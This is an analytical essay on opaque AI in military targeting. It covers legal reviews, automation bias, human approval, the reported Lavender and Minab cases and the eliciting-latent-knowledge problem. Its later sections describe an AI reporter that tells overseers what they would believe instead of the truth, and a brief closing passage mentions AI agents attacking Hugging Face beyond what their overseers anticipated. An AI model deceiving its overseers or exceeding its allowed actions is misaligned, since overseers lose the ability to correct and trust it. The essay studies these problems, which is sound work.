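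Wood compares an opaque system to a military dog. A handler can't know what the dog is thinking, but after long training together he knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain the dog's behaviour better than the handler but predict it less accurately. As evidence, Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same.

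The comparison works well for a system that stays the same and has a regular handler, but badly for one that its developer retrains every few weeks, because the handler's experience was with an earlier version. An enemy also can't usually buy the dog and test what confuses it. Wood excludes some difficult cases by assuming that states act in good faith, set their systems to avoid false targets even if that means missing real ones, and don't let the systems learn in the field.

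Wood's account of how accidents happen is more persuasive. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Wood attributes the mistake to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. Explaining how the system worked internally would not obviously have corrected any of these problems.

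He also points out that opacity matters more for some decisions than for others. In a DARPA competition, AI pilots reliably beat human ones in several aspects of simulated dogfights. Nobody could fully explain their manoeuvres, but that matters less in a dogfight, where a pilot is unlikely to mistake a civilian for the enemy.

### Trust as a matter of degree

Boothby generalizes that last point. He mostly asks questions, such as whether good test results are enough if a system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons and could later apply the same logic with disastrous results. But he expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with the required level depending on what a system does and what happens if it fails.

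A state would set thresholds in national policy, and its weapons reviewers would apply them. Boothby imagines a scale from zero to ten. Most uses of force would require a high score, and a decision to launch a nuclear weapon might require a ten. A commander could then assume that she may lawfully use any system her state issues, within the limits that came with it.

This matches how people treat most dangerous equipment, but confidence is hard to measure. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a seven, or whether a system with excellent test results and no explanation should score higher than one with good results and a partial explanation. A ten also seems unattainable for an opaque system, since no finite number of tests could establish absolute confidence. The other two positions can both be expressed on Boothby's scale, but the scale doesn't resolve the disagreement about how much an explanation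 should count.

### One recogniser in two places

To compare the three positions, suppose a weapon attacks whatever its recognition model labels "military". The model gives no explanations, and in tests at sea it correctly labelled 98% of military vessels and 98% of civilian ones.

A navy first uses the model in a stretch of sea closed to merchant traffic, which contains 90 enemy warships and 10 civilian ships that have ignored the warnings. If the tests were representative, the model will label about 88 of the warships and, on average, 0.2 of the civilian ships "military", so only about one in 440 of its "military" labels will be wrong.

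An army then installs the same model on a drone, with some retraining, and sends it over a town with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. If we generously assume that the model is still right about 98% of vehicles of each kind, it will correctly label 98 military vehicles but also label 198 civilian vehicles "military". About two-thirds of its targets will be civilian, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

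Its accuracy would probably change too. A warship is a military objective by its nature and looks like one from most directions. A white van may be a lawful target while it is carrying mortar shells and a civilian vehicle again that evening, so the image may contain nothing the model could use to determine which it is.

| Position | Facts it needs | At sea | In the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | What information led to each label, and how the model weighed it | Missing, though other evidence may support the attack | Missing |
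| Kwik and Van Engers | How inputs affect outputs, and where the model is weak | Partly obtainable by testing | Probably not obtainable |
| Wood | Whether trained handlers can predict its failures | Plausible | Not shown |
| Boothby | A threshold for this use, and evidence that the model meets it | Could pass | Would need far better evidence |

The law seems to permit the weapon at sea under strict conditions. Test conditions must resemble the waters and weather where the weapon will be used. The navy must keep civilian traffic out or check for it separately, and it needs some other way to spare hospital ships and crews that have surrendered. This is close to existing practice. The ICRC (2026) reports that states already use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision.

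In the town, the weapon would be unlawful on any of these views, even if its decisions could be explained. A perfect explanation would only confirm that the model recognised the shape of a van and had no information about what was inside.

The two positions would differ more sharply in a busy harbour. Suppose the model performs well in tests there, but most of the warships in its training images were moored beside naval cranes, and it has learned to rely partly on the cranes. Interpretability work might expose this before anyone uses the weapon, while tests in the same harbour could easily miss it. Wood would presumably welcome this work, since it happens at the design stage. He and Kwik and Van Engers disagree about what a reviewer should do if nobody can do it. Kwik and Van Engers's argument implies that the reviewer should probably refuse approval, whereas Wood's would still allow approval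 if the weapon's handlers had enough experience to predict its mistakes.

### Are soldiers any less opaque?

Wood points out that human minds are opaque as well, and that a commander who sends soldiers into a tunnel can't say exactly what they will do there. If she may rely on their training and record without knowing how their brains work, it can look like a double standard to reject a machine with an equally good record because its decisions can't be explained.

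Boothby accepts that humans make mistakes, and thinks they probably make more as warfare gets faster. But he suggests that people can identify and understand a human error, forgive it, and learn from it. With an AI system, investigators may not find out in time, or at all, what went wrong.

Boothby's point is only partly right. A soldier's account of why he fired may be wrong even if he is sincere. If the military has kept the right records, engineers can rerun a model's fatal decision with one factor changed at a time, which nobody can do with a soldier. They can then send any correction they find to every copy of the system. Boothby's point holds when the evidence is gone, as it often will be if the weapon destroys itself on impact, or when the correction creates a new fault that nobody can find.

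There are better reasons to treat soldiers and networks differently. Commanders have known people all their lives, so they can guess how a soldier will react to something new, such as a wedding party firing into the air. They have no comparable basis for predicting a network's response. Every copy of a network may also make the same error, whereas a soldier's misunderstanding usually stays within his unit. A soldier who is unsure can also wait, shout a question or refuse to fire.

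These differences justify demanding more evidence about a machine, but not necessarily an explanation of its decisions. A fair comparison would test people and machines in the same conditions and count their errors. If human crews misidentified 4% of vessels in the closed sea area and the model misidentified 2%, the crews' ability to discuss their mistakes would be a weak reason to insist on using them. In the town, the comparison would have to include soldiers who can stop a van and look inside.

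### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Rudin disputed the performance-explainability trade-off, the belief that better models are harder to explain. Kwik and Van Engers largely accept it, because programmers often can't write rules for complicated tasks, such as telling a threatening approach from a harmless one, and have to train a model instead. Militaries will therefore want opaque models most in complicated places such as towns, where a weapon's behavior is also hardest to foresee.

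The trade-off doesn't arise for weapons that already work well with simple rules. Besides the guns that defend ships, Wood cites anti-radiation missiles, which home in on signals from radar stations and jammers.

When a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one, the law doesn't automatically favour the readable model. Article 57 requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm. If a readable model were right about 95% of the vehicles in the town, it would wrongly label 495 civilian vehicles, compared with 198 for the opaque one. Neither model would be acceptable alone, but as one source among several for a human analyst, the opaque model would create far fewer false leads.

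That reasoning works only if both accuracy figures hold in the town. If the opaque model had relied on something found only in the test images and its accuracy fell to 90% in the town, it would wrongly label 990 civilian vehicles. An apparent trade-off between accuracy and explainability may be a trade-off between a high test score and dependable performance elsewhere. A reviewer should ask for both models' results in several new places before accepting that choosing the explainable model would lead to more deaths.

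Kwik and Van Engers list drawbacks of interpretability besides reduced accuracy, including expense and development time. Designers may also have to stop a system from learning in the field, or remove random variation that keeps an enemy from exploiting patterns in its behavior. Kwik and Van Engers concede that better performance might save more lives, and call for more debate about the right balance. They firmly conclude only that a state may not give up all interpretability in pursuit of performance.

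### Intent and responsibility

After an unlawful strike, a state has to investigate, prevent a repetition and, for the most serious violations, prosecute. Opacity makes each of these harder, but it doesn't transfer responsibility to the machine, because the relevant obligations apply to persons.

The biggest obstacle to prosecution is intent. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a person is generally guilty only if they meant to cause a result or knew that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who had no idea that a recognition model would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier neither meant to hit the ambulance nor knew that it would be hit. In some legal systems it is enough that she knew of a risk and accepted it, but Kwik and Van Engers think a prosecution would fail even under this lower standard if she understood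 nothing about how the system worked.

They illustrate the problem with the case of Michael Coscia, a US trader whose conviction for market manipulation a federal appeals court upheld in 2017. His software placed false orders, and the court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this. If he had only asked for maximum profit and the software had learned to place false orders by itself, his intent would have been much harder to prove. Opacity could similarly protect an officer who asks for a system that destroys as many rocket launchers as possible and avoids asking what else it destroys.

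But a prosecutor doesn't always need to know how a system works. In the town, if a commander had read the test report and knew roughly how many civilian vehicles there were, she could work out that the weapon would attack many of them. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events, even though nobody could explain any single error. If the reviewer had approved the weapon only for use at sea, that restriction would be further evidence of what the commander knew. The hardest cases to prosecute are failures that testing had not revealed and that no restriction covered.

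Opacity can also make it hard to assign responsibility for what caused the harm. If a gust of wind carries a missile into a block of flats, the person who launched it can still be legally responsible if a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. With an opaque system, a court may be unable to tell whether the cause was the weather, the user's instructions or an enemy's attempt at disguise, and so can't decide whether anyone should have foreseen the result. Kwik and Van Engers cite a prediction that courts will hesitate to blame the end user in such cases.

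On Boothby's account, commanders may also assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful. A commander who used a weapon within the limits set by its review would have a good defence. Attention would shift to the officials who approved the weapon, but they may also have a defence if they followed the accepted procedure. The state can still be responsible under international law when no individual is guilty, although nobody would be tried for the deaths.

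## Does human approval of each decision solve the problem?

A common answer to worries about opaque military AI is to keep a "human in the loop", so that the system can recommend a strike but a person must approve it. A court then has someone to question, and that person has a last chance to notice a mistake. The guard imagined by Wood and Rebera did what an approving officer is supposed to do when he watched the video and dismissed a false alert. His case was easy, though, because he could see that the man was unarmed.

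### The intention gap

The cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz considers human approval an illusory safeguard because people don't fully understand the inner workings of the systems they are supposed to oversee. He argues this in an April 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review, listed in the Italian edition as *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes his central idea, the "intention gap", as the difference between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before a strike.

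Maoz uses a strike on a munitions factory as an example. In one version of such a case, a system recommends hitting the factory's storage building and displays a 90% chance of success. The officer confirms that the factory is a lawful target and approves the strike. Her screen doesn't show that the 90% depends on the explosion spreading to a hospital next door, which would keep fire crews busy while the factory burned. She has unknowingly approved a plan that in effect includes an attack on the hospital.

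This can happen if the system's objective counts only damage to the factory, because anything that delays the fire crews then raises the score. The officer can't detect this by examining the recommendation more closely, because the target and the probability are both accurate.

She could still have found the hospital on a map. Article 57 requires her to take feasible precautions whatever the software displays, and a separate estimate of civilian harm would have warned her. The gap is more dangerous when the harm comes from damage to something she would not think to check, such as a power line that supplies a water plant in the next town.

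The LessWrong reply agrees with Maoz that researchers should study the internals of these systems, but objects to his proposal to use tools developed for studying human intentions. It treats any account of a system's "reasons" as a hypothesis and proposes that militaries measure what the system does under the conditions of use. They would divide targeting software into small components and publish the error rate of each. One component might only estimate civilian harm, and another might only flag out-of-date reference data. The military would have to show that a component did better than the existing human process on the same task before adopting it.

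According to the reply, nobody expects a naval officer to understand a Tomahawk missile's guidance algorithm before authorising a launch. She has to know what the missile can do and when it fails, and she is accountable for launching it on that basis.

This approach works well for the factory, because a separate harm estimator would flag the hospital whatever the first system was optimising. The approach would help less with the power line, unless the estimator's developers had thought to include water supplies, and it has the same limits as all behavioural testing. The human baseline would also be hard to establish, because militaries seldom disclose how often their own targeting goes wrong.

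Maoz and the reply differ over what an officer most needs to know. Whichever is right, the knowledge helps only if she is prepared to act on it and disagree with the machine.

### People tend to follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that this bias can persist even when the person has contradictory evidence in front of her.

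In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments on advice about whether to kill. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for friend or enemy. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it showed a friend or an enemy and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the decision.

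The first experiment had 135 participants and the second had 423. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but after the robot's advice, accuracy fell to roughly 50%, the level of chance. The robot's physical presence made no difference, and a more humanlike appearance made little.

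The participants weren't soldiers, and the task left them with only a faint memory of an image. Deferring to a second opinion is often sensible when your own evidence is that poor. But an officer who approves targets may have equally poor evidence. If she knows only what the system shows her, she has little basis for overruling it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, also published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how confidently the adviser was described also affected how much people relied on the advice.

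This survey of the general public compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned. But if learning does produce the pattern, a one-hour introduction to a targeting system could make operators more inclined to over-rely on it. An army would have to test its operators after training to find out.

### Do explanations make people more careful?

Neither experiment was designed to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance, but studies of civilian tasks have had mixed results. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation that is equally persuasive in both cases doesn't help an approving officer spot wrong recommendations, and it makes the officer more likely to approve them.

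In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations with designs that force people to think, for instance by making them answer before they see the advice. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a military that chose software based on operators' preferences could pick a less effective design. Answering first does not always prevent over-reliance, since Holbrook's participants also committed to an answer before abandoning it.

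In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported more encouraging results from five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made it much easier to check the AI's answer than to work it out. This probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. People can see at once whether a highlighted route through a maze crosses a wall, but a heat map over a photograph of a building gives an officer no comparable way to check the AI's answer.

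The most useful explanation for a targeting officer may therefore be a mundane one, such as "This building is a barracks, according to an entry last confirmed in 2016." She can see from it what to check next, even though it doesn't describe how the network works.

### Twenty seconds with Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported on Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. At one stage of the war, it had reportedly marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

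According to the officers, personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. One officer said he had added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate before authorising its wider use.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held across the list, roughly 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male could catch an error only if the system had marked a woman. It would not have caught a policeman or a male aid worker whose phone records resembled a fighter's, so even a perfectly attentive officer making this check would have approved a strike on him.

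The Israeli army disputed this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the requirements of international law. The officers were anonymous and nobody has published the sample check, so outsiders can't establish the true review times or error rate. In both accounts, software organised the information and people approved the strikes, but the accounts differ on how much checking those people did.

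### The first day of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This average doesn't measure how long people had to review each target, because planners can prepare lists beforehand and many people can work in parallel. But officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available to finalise targets.

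The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the operation. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

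The places hit that morning included the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

Reporters learned a lot about the strike from open sources. Within days, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) concluded that the school had probably been hit in a precision strike on a neighbouring military complex, perhaps because of outdated targeting information. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* described an analysis of images and video that identified at least one American Tomahawk missile. Its headline suggests that anyone who searched for the school online could have found it.

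Official confirmation has been slower. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. In an interview carried by WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), NPR said it had confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was still under way.

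Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from people describing an unreleased inquiry. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by about 2017 and a football field the following year. In 2019 an analyst recorded some of these changes, but in a system separate from the targeting database.

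Bloomberg, citing the New York Times, also reported that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is slightly hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018 that already showed a football field. The officials may have used different images or failed to recognise what was in them. Only the full report could settle which, and newer data would fix the first problem but not the second.

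The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and said some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

| Claim about Minab | Basis so far |
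|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Preliminary Pentagon finding, confirmed by NPR; images and video |
| The targeting database wrongly listed the site as military | Officials' accounts of the unreleased inquiry; consistent with satellite images |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Officials' accounts; Palantir says this was not its responsibility |
| AI chose the school as a target without a human decision | Not established by the reporting, as The New Indian Express stresses |
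| A hidden aim in the software caused the strike | No published evidence |

The LessWrong reply to Maoz refers to "the model that helped select that target", which goes beyond the public record. Maven was part of the process that produced the campaign's targets, but nobody has published evidence of what any model contributed to this target. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but its finding was about the conduct of the United States, not software.

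If the officials are right, the staff wrongly took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked. If Maven had no function for detecting outdated records, it would have given no warning whether the building was a barracks or a school, so the absence of a warning was not evidence of either.

Human approval didn't prevent the strike because the approvers apparently relied on the same faulty record as the software. A component that checked the age of data might have prevented the strike, as the reply suggests, and after the attack Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets. But someone has to act on such a component's warnings. If it had flagged 400 of the first day's targets and each took five minutes to re-check, the checks would have taken about 33 hours of work at a time when the order was to go faster.

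Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, called the military's assumptions about how people will work with advanced AI unrealistic. It focuses on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions don't match their beliefs. An officer who believes she checks every target, but has time to check only a few, could ask for fewer targets, or she could gradually come to regard a glance as a check.

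### When a person makes the result worse

Some critics argue that a human approver can be harmful. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, points out that it is an empirical question whether a weapon works better when a person approves its decisions. A ship's missile defences, for example, may have to react faster than anybody can think, and if the ship is safer without an approver, safety can't be the reason for having one.

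Kahn gives a similar example from aviation. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. But a catapult launch is much the same every time and everyone on deck sees whether it worked, neither of which is true when people choose buildings to bomb.

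Davidovic's more troubling argument concerns systems that give operators time to think. She describes CODE, a US programme for groups of drones in which an operator draws the search area, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. These three checks are less separate than they look, because developers test such a system together with its operators, and if the combination performs badly, they often change the display or the training until operators accept the right answers.

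Suppose that testers keep rejecting correct identifications whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the distracting object from the display, and accuracy goes up. The operator still presses a button to approve each identification, but the developers have designed the screen so that she will approve it. In the field, the object might sometimes be a real school bus, and the display would then hide it from her when it should have made her refuse.

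Her argument means that a high rate of agreement between operators and a system is poor evidence of oversight. A better test would be to insert known errors among the recommendations, including kinds the developers had not used when designing the display, and count how many the operators catch. Some improvements to displays may still help, since people do misread cluttered screens.

Even with good measurements, "works better" can be ambiguous. An officer reviewing 1,000 recommended strikes, 50 of them mistakes, might block 30 of the mistakes but also 57 of the 950 lawful strikes. She would cut the number of wrongful strikes from 50 to 20 but raise the total number of wrong decisions from 50 to 77. Most people would want to keep her if the targets were suspected weapons stores, but if they were missiles approaching a crowded ship, those 57 errors could sink it. Removing the human therefore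 requires both a favourable test result and a decision about how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and the law leaves much of that decision open.

Davidovic also doubts that there is a significant moral difference between choosing one target and drawing a box within which a weapon attacks everything that fits a description, provided the information is equally good. That condition is hard to meet, because an operator who draws a box at dawn has to predict what will drive into it by noon, whereas one who picks out a van already knows something about it. The argument is stronger for a box drawn around warships in a closed stretch of sea than for one drawn in a town.

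A commander can also exercise judgment before the moment of firing. With Aegis, a ship-defence system that can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, the commander decides in advance how much autonomy it will have against each type of threat. US policy allows this because, as Kahn explains, it requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but not direct control at every moment.

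### Saving judgment for when it counts

Wood and Rebera also worry that a person in the loop may be unable to intervene, but unlike those who would remove her, they want militaries to invest in practical judgment. This is the trained ability to size up a situation and respond well without working through a rule. They think it can't be fully written down, because otherwise programmers would probably have put it into the machines already.

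Their best argument is that people can notice something important without looking for it. An officer checking an image for signs of a command post might notice a row of small, brightly painted structures and pause. A system that searches only for what its developers anticipated cannot do this. At Minab, though, this ability would have helped only someone with a recent picture and enough time to look at it.

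Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a finite resource that stress and fatigue use up. They argue that, by default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She should first try simpler systems and her own subordinates, and delegate to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making the decisions that matter. For example, a commander facing an attack from several directions might let the system intercept incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on deciding whether to strike a town.

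This seems a much better use of her attention than 20 seconds on each of several hundred names. It would also guard against gradual loss of skill, since people who rarely delegate keep practising. Wood and Rebera concede that they have no sure remedy if people always delegate the same task first.

Their test for whether she delegated too much is less convincing. They say a commander who has delegated should finish the day with close to zero judgment left on a scale from 0 to 100, because otherwise she delegated unnecessarily. But she has to choose before she knows what the enemy will do. If she delegates to save judgment for a second attack that never comes, finishing with 40 doesn't mean she chose badly. Planning to finish at zero would also leave her with no judgment for a surprise that night.

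The approach depends on commanders knowing when their own judgment is failing, which tired people are often bad at. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by having superiors take the decision away from anyone unfit to make it. Those superiors would need to be less exhausted than their subordinates and willing to accept fewer strikes. If the order to attack quickly comes from the top, as it reportedly did in the war with Iran, a reviewer of good character may get no more time than any other reviewer.

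### Handlers instead of users

In his 2026 paper on trust and teaming, Wood builds on the comparison with a military dog and proposes replacing the "user" of an opaque system with a handler. The handler is responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler is responsible for the decision to take off the muzzle. An officer can order the handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler has to judge whether using it would be lawful and refuse if it wouldn't.

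The main practical change is that handlers would start working with the system during its training. They would learn what data developers had used, watch the system make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. After each mission they would help technicians find faults, and they would have a say in any retraining. Wood thinks you can't buy a finished AI system and expect to use it responsibly, just as you can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey you.

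This partly answers the objection that frequent retraining makes a handler's experience obsolete, since she would be present for the retraining. It also gives her independent knowledge of how often the adviser is wrong and in what circumstances, which the participants in Holbrook's experiments lacked. An officer who has fooled a recognition system with a tarpaulin will probably check the system's output more carefully when a tarpaulin is in view.

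Wood acknowledges limits to the comparison. Mistakes can spread from one network to another, which doesn't happen with dogs, and people can become too attached to their machines. He cites a news report about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests that handlers train with the software and load it into a vehicle only before a mission, so that they still have their software partner if the vehicle is lost.

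The lack of feedback is a more serious difficulty. A dog handler becomes good at predicting her dog because she sees most of its mistakes soon after it makes them. A targeting officer may never learn that a building was a school. The Pentagon had still not published its account of the Minab strike more than seven months later. Without that information, an officer's growing confidence in the system would reflect only how many recommendations she had approved. Training exercises could provide feedback, but only for the conditions they reproduced.

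The approach also works best when one person can get to know one system. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and at Minab the critical weakness was a database entry that existed before the software processed it. Someone who had spent months learning how a recognition model behaves might still have trusted that entry. That person would need to check the data as well as the model, and would need the authority to hold back a target until someone obtained a newer photograph.

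## What changes when a system knows more than the people checking it?

Someone with a recent photograph could have caught the mistake at Minab. Some mistakes are harder to catch, because the checker can't tell a good output from a bad one even with all the evidence and plenty of time.

Suppose a system produces plans that are good or bad by some agreed standard, but the person checking them can do little better than guess which are good. She then has to rely on either the system's report about a plan or a proxy, something observable that usually accompanies a good plan, such as a high score in a simulator. Both can work as long as they reflect the plan's real quality. But a system that searches for plans with favorable reports or high scores may find some that are bad by the agreed standard.

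As problems get harder, a larger share of the plans that even a fairly good checker approves will be bad. Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate plans, 50 of them good, and presents one at random from those the checker would approve. She recognises every good plan, but 2% of the bad ones fool her, so she would approve 50 good plans and 19 bad ones. The plan she receives has a 28% chance of being bad. On a harder problem, where only 5 of the 1,000 plans are good, the same 2% error rate would let through about 20 bad ones, and the chance rises to 80%.

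### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault in which an AI system operates the machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and computes what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence with the best rating.

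Many sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might trap the thief, while another might let him leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. In both cases the footage appears to show the diamond on its pedestal, so both sequences get the same rating.

The predictor can predict the footage correctly in the second case only if its internal computation somehow reflects the tampering. It then has latent knowledge, meaning that its prediction depends on information it contains but the people watching the footage don't have. This doesn't require consciousness. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such information.

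An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can't supply the right answers in complicated cases, so they train the reporter on simple ones and hope that it also answers truthfully in the rest. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into terms people use. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer. The two reporters give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, but when the thief has put up a picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

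Mistakes by the people who label the training cases make this worse. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and miss the tampering in 100. The direct translator matches 99% of their labels and the human simulator matches all of them, so training favours the simulator. If they made no mistakes, the two would tie, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

A military system might plan strikes on rocket launchers, with analysts rating the results from overhead images. A burning launcher and a burning decoy look alike from above, so the system would get the same reward for hitting either. A reporter trained on the analysts' labels might learn to answer whether an analyst would think the launcher was destroyed, rather than whether it was.

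More sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues agree that installing them is sensible. But they worry that sufficiently complex plans could defeat those too, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. Their counterexample proves that training on easy cases can produce a human simulator, but not that it usually will, and they find it plausible that translating the predictor's information is the more natural solution. Still, the lie-detecting probes fitted only on honest answers ran into a related problem.

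### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be missing, but a system might also use ideas that people have no words for. Even an honest reporter would struggle to explain those ideas. Chess is a good place to look for them because people have studied it for centuries and machines are now much better at it.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its activations for concepts that human players lack. They treated a concept as a direction v that separates the line of play AlphaZero chose from a weaker line it considered and rejected. At every step of the two lines, they required

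v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the chosen and rejected lines. (For concepts that involve avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) Many directions may satisfy this, so they picked the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

They then filtered the candidates twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it and tested that version on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find concepts that were new to people, they kept only the ones they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

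Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
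| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four players went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a study of four players is only a proof of concept, and that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves on unrelated positions would help to show how much of the improvement came from that habit rather than from learning the concepts.

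In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Although the detour looks pointless, the pawn advance weakens Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without the advance, the same sacrifice loses.

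So people can learn some of the machine knowledge that even the best human experts lack. But the conditions were unusually good. The players were in the top 0.004% of those with an international ranking, and they could play through AlphaZero's solutions move by move to see where they led. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from another strong chess network. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers that drive its better play. The information that contributes most to a system's skill may therefore be the hardest to put into familiar terms.

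### Air combat and hacking

Air combat is the best-known military example of machines outperforming experts. In August 2020, in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The program had exact data on its opponent's position, which no real pilot has, and both sides could use only guns. It also made head-on attacks that the pilot's training rules forbade because of the risk of collision. In 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16 against a crewed one in actual flight, with safety pilots on board, but DARPA didn't publish who won.

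Cyber operations have moved further beyond simulation, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The overseers of OpenAI's agents clearly did not anticipate what the agents could do. But investigators could later reconstruct much of the attack from the records, so people were able to understand the knowledge the agents had used.

Air combat and hacking are narrow skills, and it is clear whether a pilot has shot down the other aircraft or a hacker has gotten in. Skill at either doesn't show that an AI system can plan a military campaign better than a competent staff.

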